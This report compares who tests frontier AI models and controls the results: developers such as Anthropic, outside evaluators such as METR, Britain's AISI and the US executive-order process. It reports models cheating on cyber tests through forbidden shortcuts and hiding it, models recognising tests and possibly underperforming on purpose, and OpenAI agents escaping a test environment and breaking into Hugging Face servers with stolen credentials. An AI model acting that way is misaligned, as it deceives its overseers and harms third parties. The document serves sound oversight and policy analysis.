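# Who should evaluate frontier AI models and control the results: international institutions compared

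## What frontier AI evaluations are and which powers are in dispute

Frontier AI evaluation is the structured testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave, and how well safeguards against misuse work. Developers test their own models, and some also let in outside researchers or government institutes. The results bear on whether a company should train, sell or withhold a model. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should produce the results, who should see them and who may act on them. Since 2023, politicians, scholars and company heads have proposed international bodies to do some or all of this work.

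A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), an early argument for this kind of testing, gives two reasons to watch such models closely: they can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand a new kind of model less well than a familiar one. Models can acquire dangerous abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor expected.

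### How an evaluation runs

To test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testers first have to decide what to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), asks testers to settle why they are testing before they start, and then to define the exact ability at issue. "Knows a lot of biology" is too vague, but testers might be able to measure whether the model can tell an untrained person why a laboratory procedure failed.

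They also need a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which some duty or restriction begins. A hypothetical threshold would be reached if novices with the model completed twice as many steps of a procedure as novices with only a search engine. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before the test, because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to argue afterwards that the threshold was too low.

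The testers then draw out the model's best performance, a stage the guide calls capability elicitation. They reword instructions, look for ways to reduce refusals, and adjust the set-up over successive runs. A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, so a careless tester can mistake the effects of a poor prompt for a lack of ability. According to the guide, testers can also make the opposite error by tuning a set-up so closely to one test that the score doesn't reflect performance on anything else.

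Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions and harder for open-ended ones, where the grader, often another language model, works from a list of criteria. The guide recommends that people check a sample of the automatic grades. Neither format shows directly whether a person gets further with the model than without it, so testers measure this with a human uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who have, say, only an internet search.

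An evaluation score does not by itself establish how much risk a model poses. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to cause harm from its propensity, or tendency, to do so. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Someone must then weigh this assessment against the safeguards and the planned release before deciding what to do. The options include changing the training method, narrowing the release, training a smaller model, pausing training, and not releasing the model at all.

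### What a tester may use

How much of this a tester can do depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into four levels.

| Level | What the tester may use | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | The public product | How the product behaves with its safeguards on; these can hide what the model could do, and any danger comes to light only after the sale |
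| Black-box | Prompts and answers before release; sometimes also the model's written reasoning, or a version without refusals and filters | Obvious dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards; with the extras, whether a poor answer is a refusal or a real limit |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word; further training on the tester's own data | Steadier estimates of ability, and harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out |
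| White-box | A full view of the model's internal activity, with the means to alter it | Abilities and behaviour that prompts miss entirely, including signs that a model is underperforming on purpose |

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A tester with grey-box access might work out details of the model's design from the probabilities, and a version without refusals would be dangerous if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers while the tester works through a controlled connection. White-box methods have proved useful on models that anyone can download, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed commercial model.

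The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run cyber tests with the developers' misuse filters switched off to find the models' maximum capability. It notes that the public cannot buy the models in that form. The results therefore show what the models can do, which may be more than a customer can do with them. A tester without access to the unfiltered models can measure only what a customer can do.

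Documents and time also matter. A tester who knows what went into the training data, or how the developer ran its own tests, can spot gaps that prompting alone would not show. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers mostly reuse existing tests because they lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. More of one kind of access does not make up for too little of another. For example, a hidden trigger may be very hard to find by prompting, however many documents the tester has.

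### Why a result is a judgement

An evaluation's result depends on test conditions that the evaluator chooses. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies to AISI's test set-up, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, and to tasks that resemble those in its own narrow collection. AISI adds that this budget leads it to understate what frontier models can do.

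Scores can also be too high. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one such exercise, from OpenAI and Anthropic, resorted to shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. A model that gets the string this way passes the task without showing the skill. AISI found that models did not reliably admit this when asked, and that their written reasoning often showed no sign of it, so someone has to review the model's actions.

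A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which came from tests. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

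That experiment measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked outright. It did not measure whether they notice tests unprompted, or whether they behave differently when they do. The evidence on whether they behave differently is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which a model's covert misbehaviour rose when experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fell when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of models with downloadable weights. The effect probably depends on the model and the test. In tests for dangerous abilities, the particular fear is that a model will deliberately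 do badly. Li and colleagues want testers to publish a measure of awareness next to each safety result.

A reassuring result deserves less trust than an alarming one. If a model guides a novice through a hard procedure without cheating, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have had too little time, or the model may have held back. Competent people can disagree about which explanation is right, and they have few settled rules for deciding. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

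### Three powers

In debates about "oversight" of frontier AI, people tend to treat three separable powers as one.

- **The power to test** means getting access to the model and choosing the threat, the threshold and the method.
- **The power over the results** means holding them and deciding who else may read them.
- **The power to act** covers anything from demanding a repair to forbidding the sale or stopping the training.

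A university laboratory might test a model at the developer's invitation, under a confidentiality agreement, and find something alarming. It tells the company, which publishes one reassuring paragraph. The ministry that could ban the product sees only that paragraph, in the newspaper, and the laboratory is not allowed to tell it more. Only the company, which has a commercial interest in selling the product, both knows what the laboratory found and can act on it.

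Publishing everything would solve that problem, but Charnock and colleagues point out that full records of a biological test may name particular pathogens or show how to get past a safeguard. When members of the international network met researchers and companies in San Diego in 2025, they agreed that testers should explain their methods and state their uncertainties. What to share and what to withhold remained open, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Much of the dispute is about limited disclosure, specifically whether a regulator, allied governments or even rivals should see the full report.

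### The example finding

All of this is harder when several countries are involved. In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trains a model in a data centre in country B and sells it in country C. A test then suggests that the model gives novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon (the "example finding").

The test result is only suggestive, for the reasons above. The company may say that the testers used a version that isn't for sale, or that the novices never handled anything dangerous. Another team might get a different result. The powers to act are also split between countries. Country A can give orders to the company, country B can reach the computers, and country C can keep the product off its market. The person who misuses the model may live in a fourth country, and the outbreak may start in a fifth, whose government has no power over the company, the computers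 or the sale and may never have heard of the test.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that regulates, because people can use AI products across borders and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders too. It adds that a state may regulate too lightly because it wants the geopolitical advantages of advanced AI. Country A might therefore know about the finding and prefer not to draw attention to it. Any institution that claims a role in such a case has to say who tests, who sees the results and what happens if they are bad.

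### Where the international proposals came from

Most of the ideas still under discussion took shape within a few months in 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI that May and written by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's version would inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

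On 18 July 2023, the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Ho and colleagues, writing the same month, gave these models different roles. They saw the IPCC as a precedent for building agreement about what the risks are, and the nuclear and aviation agencies as precedents for setting standards and perhaps checking that states and companies comply.

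In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for an AI body modelled on the UN's climate science panel in an article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller version. Its co-authors included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their panel would assess the evidence on AI capabilities and risks but have no regulatory authority. They hoped that companies would share detailed information with a body that protected their intellectual property.

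OpenAI's agency would both test models and act on the results, while the panel would weigh evidence and leave action to governments. That makes the panel much easier to set up, but it could do little about the example finding except report it.

The climate panel appealed as a model because it offered governments a way to agree on facts before they agreed on policy. There were more reasons for the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on it and found the same similarities repeatedly: a technology with both peaceful and military uses, harm on the scale of whole societies, and a contest between great powers. It also found recurring objections. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private firms lead the work, and nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Guterres had raised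 the first two objections in the speech in which he recommended the IAEA as a model, telling the Council that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace". Many of the writers in Hatz's review conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several would rather borrow functions from a number of them.

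## Testing by developers and the outside evaluators they invite

Most testing of frontier models takes place inside the companies that build them. The developer sets its own capability thresholds, runs the tests, agrees terms with any outside evaluators it invites, and decides whether to release the model. It reports the outcome in a system card, a technical document released with the model that describes its abilities, the tests and the safeguards.

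Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those filters in Mythos, which it offers only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It says that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions, but it makes those decisions itself.

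The thresholds come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

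Anthropic can also change these rules, even though it is the company that has to obey them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a periodic assessment of all its models, includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. A revision may well be an improvement, because early thresholds were often vague.

### What outside evaluators get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.1 before release at Anthropic's invitation. It had 10 business days to send prompts to the model through an API, a connection to the company's servers, and could read the model's written reasoning. Ten business days is half the time the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AISI had only eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude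 Opus 4.6 the following February.

METR ran only a few tests of its own: an open-ended research project, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual reasoning problems. Mythos 5.1 did strikingly well in the contest but performed below expert level on the other two. Otherwise, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

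Two footnotes in METR's statement, which Anthropic printed in the system card, limit what readers can conclude from it. In one, METR says it used a further source it cannot disclose, so outsiders cannot check that part of its reasoning. In the other, it says it was collecting evidence about the model's research ability and did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR's testing therefore doesn't imply that it endorsed Anthropic's risk judgement.

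METR had more freedom in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read those models' reasoning, and review unpublished evidence about how the companies keep AI agents under control. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then had no editorial control over the public report, so they couldn't soften its conclusions, but METR needed their approval to disclose unpublished evidence, so they could withhold evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

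METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the breadth and depth of this access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR now thinks that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than checking a single model at its public release, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. One reason to agree is that testing models only before public release would miss those that are never released. Anthropic's August report covered two models that the company has no plans to release publicly.

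Groups without an invitation have to work from the published documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It compared the system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were, but did not evaluate the models themselves.

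### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version of the model on 9 November 2026, again offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to vetted users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, describes a test in which participants had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and in one about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the results, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and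 Anthropic found that the model cited loosely relevant papers and overrated small variations on existing work.

The model apparently saved skilled people weeks of labour but still lacked a specialist's judgement. Because CB-2 is about replacing the specialist, Anthropic could report such large time savings and still place the model below the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects to Anthropic's method of gathering a lot of data and then deciding by intuition. Mowshowitz wants to know what higher number would have met the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic fixed the wording of CB-2 in advance but has not said what test result would satisfy it.

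Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, and that model's card shows how much such conclusions depend on judgement. Anthropic does set numerical marks for individual tests. On two long virology tasks, the mark for notable capability was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. Those tests concern CB-1, which Anthropic already assumes its recent models have reached. But the model also beat the mark on a CB-2 test, in which it had to predict whether altered virus shells would work.

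Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient, so it also asked experts to plan attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts generally used an earlier version that didn't refuse requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found were worse in that version than in the finished model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

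*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is an outside assessment of the same evidence. The reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they object that the verdict depends too heavily on a few people, perhaps fewer than ten experts in all and only three for chemical weapons. Those three chemists disagreed so widely that adding a fourth could change the result.

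The reviewers also suspect that one automated test underestimated the model. The model had to analyse and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its performance with that of 57 human participants. The humans had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers value a human specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour and estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They ask Anthropic to settle this by rerunning the test with a larger budget, or to justify the budget it chose.

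The reviewers' most serious objection is that Anthropic disclosed no third party's assessment of the biological and chemical risk. Anthropic chose specialist firms to help build the tests and outside experts to sit on the panels, but no outside organisation examined all the evidence and published its own conclusion, which METR did for AI research. The reviewers cite a precedent from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that has reported on one of Anthropic's risk reports. They want an assessor to see all the unpublished data behind each major release, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

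Such a check is increasingly needed because the judgment is becoming a closer call. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it called its finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable, and Mythos 5.2 modestly more capable again, and a series of such increases can cross the threshold even if no single one looks decisive.

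Anthropic has partly dealt with this by giving Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than weaker models, although it had not placed either in CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making such early action a rule. Companies would keep the top thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. Outsiders would then at least know what Anthropic plans to do in the grey area, which it now decides case by case.

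### OpenAI's dismissals and the role of METR

The second case concerns the people inside a company on whom an outside evaluator depends. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

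On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

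Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company, and warned that its handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

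The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and "the way he communicated" could describe a serious breach or a trivial one. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. But the case matters for outside evaluation even if OpenAI's account is correct. Much of what METR learns comes from employees, through questionnaires, interviews and documents. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may never find out what it missed. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator before the work starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

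### What state law adds

Three American states have written parts of this arrangement into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

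These laws let the developer choose the thresholds and tests. Their main effect is to put the company's promises in a public document, so that a regulator or journalist can compare them with what it did. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law and the EU's code, with different risk tiers from those in its voluntary policy. The duty to report incidents helps less with evaluations. It plainly covers an escape like the one at Hugging Face, but may not cover a worrying test score before release, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

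Illinois goes further. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers covered by the law cannot decline the audits, but how much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without repeating any tests, and a company with a badly chosen threshold could pass that kind of audit every year. An auditor with access to the unpublished evidence could do what the LessWrong reviewers asked for.

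California's whistleblower protections may not resolve the worry about OpenAI's staff. The law is about reporting wrongdoing, and it is far from clear that it would cover an employee's routine conversations with METR, a private organisation that OpenAI invited.

### Whether developers should keep this role

Developers know their own models best. In assessing Mythos 5.1 against its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic gave most weight to the experience of its own staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not think it close to replacing senior researchers. An outside evaluator could not collect that evidence in 10 days. The company can also test a model repeatedly during training, long before the product is ready. But much of the expertise in biology is elsewhere, so Anthropic used outside specialists for tests and ratings. The developer's expertise is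 a good reason to include it in every evaluation, but a weaker reason to let it make the final judgment.

The pace of releases also favours the developer. Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart, and an outside body that took 20 business days to evaluate each would use up four of those weeks. Companies that expect rivals to overtake them will resist this delay. METR's answer is to assess the company at regular intervals, so the evaluation doesn't have to fit into the days before a launch. That suits slow-moving questions, such as how well a company monitors its agents, but works less well when a new model turns out to be unexpectedly good at biology. In that case, somebody has to be willing to delay the release.

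Outside testing also carries a security risk. A company can't recall stolen weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and each additional tester is another person to trust. But outsiders can work through a controlled connection, as METR did, without holding a copy of the model. Security is a good reason not to hand over weights, but it doesn't justify keeping an evaluator's conclusions from the public.

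The main argument against the arrangement is that the developer has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and would lose sales if it had. This matters even if nobody falsifies anything, because the tests leave so much to interpretation. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals ran simulated influence campaigns, its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic chose the test and might not have looked as hard for flaws if the score had been low.

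Anthropic has a fairly good record of candour. It published that result, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Outside reviewers of its biology decisions reached the same conclusion as the company, but from evidence that Anthropic had selected for publication. A developer can also become less candid or reorganise the teams that do the testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports one such reorganisation. Outsiders have little means of finding out whether a reorganisation affects the quality of testing.

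Outside evaluators are a partial remedy, and they depend on the company's goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can offer less time next year or invite someone else, so an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be tactful. There is little evidence that METR has given in to this pressure. A few days before Mowshowitz's commentary on Mythos 5.2, METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was awkward for Anthropic. In September, one of its two reasons for saying that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research was that it saw no sustained doubling of the pace because of AI. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to attack that decision. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the estimate.

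### The example finding in a developer's hands

Suppose the company in country A works as Anthropic does. Its own staff, or specialists it has chosen, run the study and find that the model gives novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon. If the weapon is already known, this finding corresponds roughly to CB-1. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached that level, and it sells them with filters, limits on who may bypass the filters, rewards for reporting ways around them, and protection against theft of the weights. Under such a policy, the company would still sell the model after checking that these measures were in place.

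An outside evaluator would see the finding only if the company had invited one to look at biology, and would need the company's approval to publish any details the company had not. Everyone else would read a summary in the system card on the day of release. If country A were the United States, state law would require a large developer to publish a framework. From 2028 an auditor in Illinois might ask how the company had reached its decision, though the model would probably have been on sale for some time by then.

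The governments of country B, which hosts the computers, and country C, where the product is on sale, have no part in this. Both can read the system card. Country C can also test the public product, but only with the filters on.

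## National institutes in Britain and the United States, and their international network

A government body has no model to sell, so it avoids the conflict of interest of a developer testing its own product. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release, but only if the developers agree. Their testing also depends on governments. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models away from the British testers, and AISI could do nothing about it.

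### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not an independent regulator. The government set it up in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

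For most of three years, developers' goodwill was enough to give AISI access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI's access has been deep, with misuse filters turned off for cyber tests, but it has sometimes lasted only days.

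AISI can test models that anyone can download without asking permission. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If AISI lost all access to closed models, it could therefore still study a given level of cyber ability, but only some months after the leading companies began selling models that had it.

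The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its findings directly to ministers, and some become public. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, a report in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*, summarises the warning that a new advance has sped up AI development and that the people behind it risk losing control.

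Members of Parliament have found the institute harder to reach. In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. A testing body inside a ministry can get a minister's attention quickly, but legislators may struggle to find out what it knows.

AISI cannot delay a release. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including the lack of statutory access to models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop. Westminster Brief reproduces an exchange in which an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, and a minister pointed to rules that apply where people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Such rules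 may restrict a harmful product, but they don't give testers access to the company before the product exists.

### How AISI lost its access

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports the official explanation that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. An official added that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

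Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI and announced that only a set of US organisations could use it. The American organisation METR had tested that model before release. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second blow to AISI in a month.

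The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because it had already begun by 1 September, the date of the system card for Mythos 5.1.

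Some delay was defensible, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to everyone who hasn't yet repaired them, and each extra tester adds some risk of a leak. But AISI tests models to find such dangers, and Britain also needs to protect its own computers. If the British have to wait for an American review, they may get the model only days before its release, or after it. The October decision stopped the White House from objecting but gave AISI no right of access, so the White House could object again.

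Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access, support a British industry of private evaluators, and do more research on how to verify that parties keep their commitments. They think it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Private evaluators and verification research are sensible additions, but they don't replace early access. An institute that stopped seeing the newest models would gradually lose the expertise that makes other countries want to learn from it.

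### CAISI and the American executive order

CAISI, which is part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, also evaluates models by agreement with their developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which major developers let CAISI evaluate models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that in earlier agreements Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public access to the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

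On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process and gave the main role to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places duties on the government and none on developers. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the process, and gave NIST only a consulting role.

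The process works as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
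4. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners.

The developer can decline at any stage that involves it. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance before release. The 30-day maximum is close to the usual period in the EU's code, so the agencies could get a reasonable amount of time if a developer agreed to all 30 days.

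The agencies running the process see the results. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so no one outside government, including the model's developer, has a right to them. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model could be extremely dangerous in biology without becoming a covered frontier model.

The Congressional Research Service sees other gaps, since major developers might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that the government would collect sensitive details about models and store them in federal systems, where attackers might look for them.

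Officials have said little about how the process works. According to a 3 August report, a White House official said the administration had settled the details but did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September the administration still had not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

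### The Federation of American Scientists' criticism

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. With no outside expert to check the work, the agency might not notice its own errors. The order also gives no criteria for a trusted partner, so a hospital or bank that the government leaves out cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked connections.

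The Federation proposes two changes that would preserve secrecy. The first is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as third-party assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't rely on money from the developers. The Federation accepts that this extra step would take time and resources. The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

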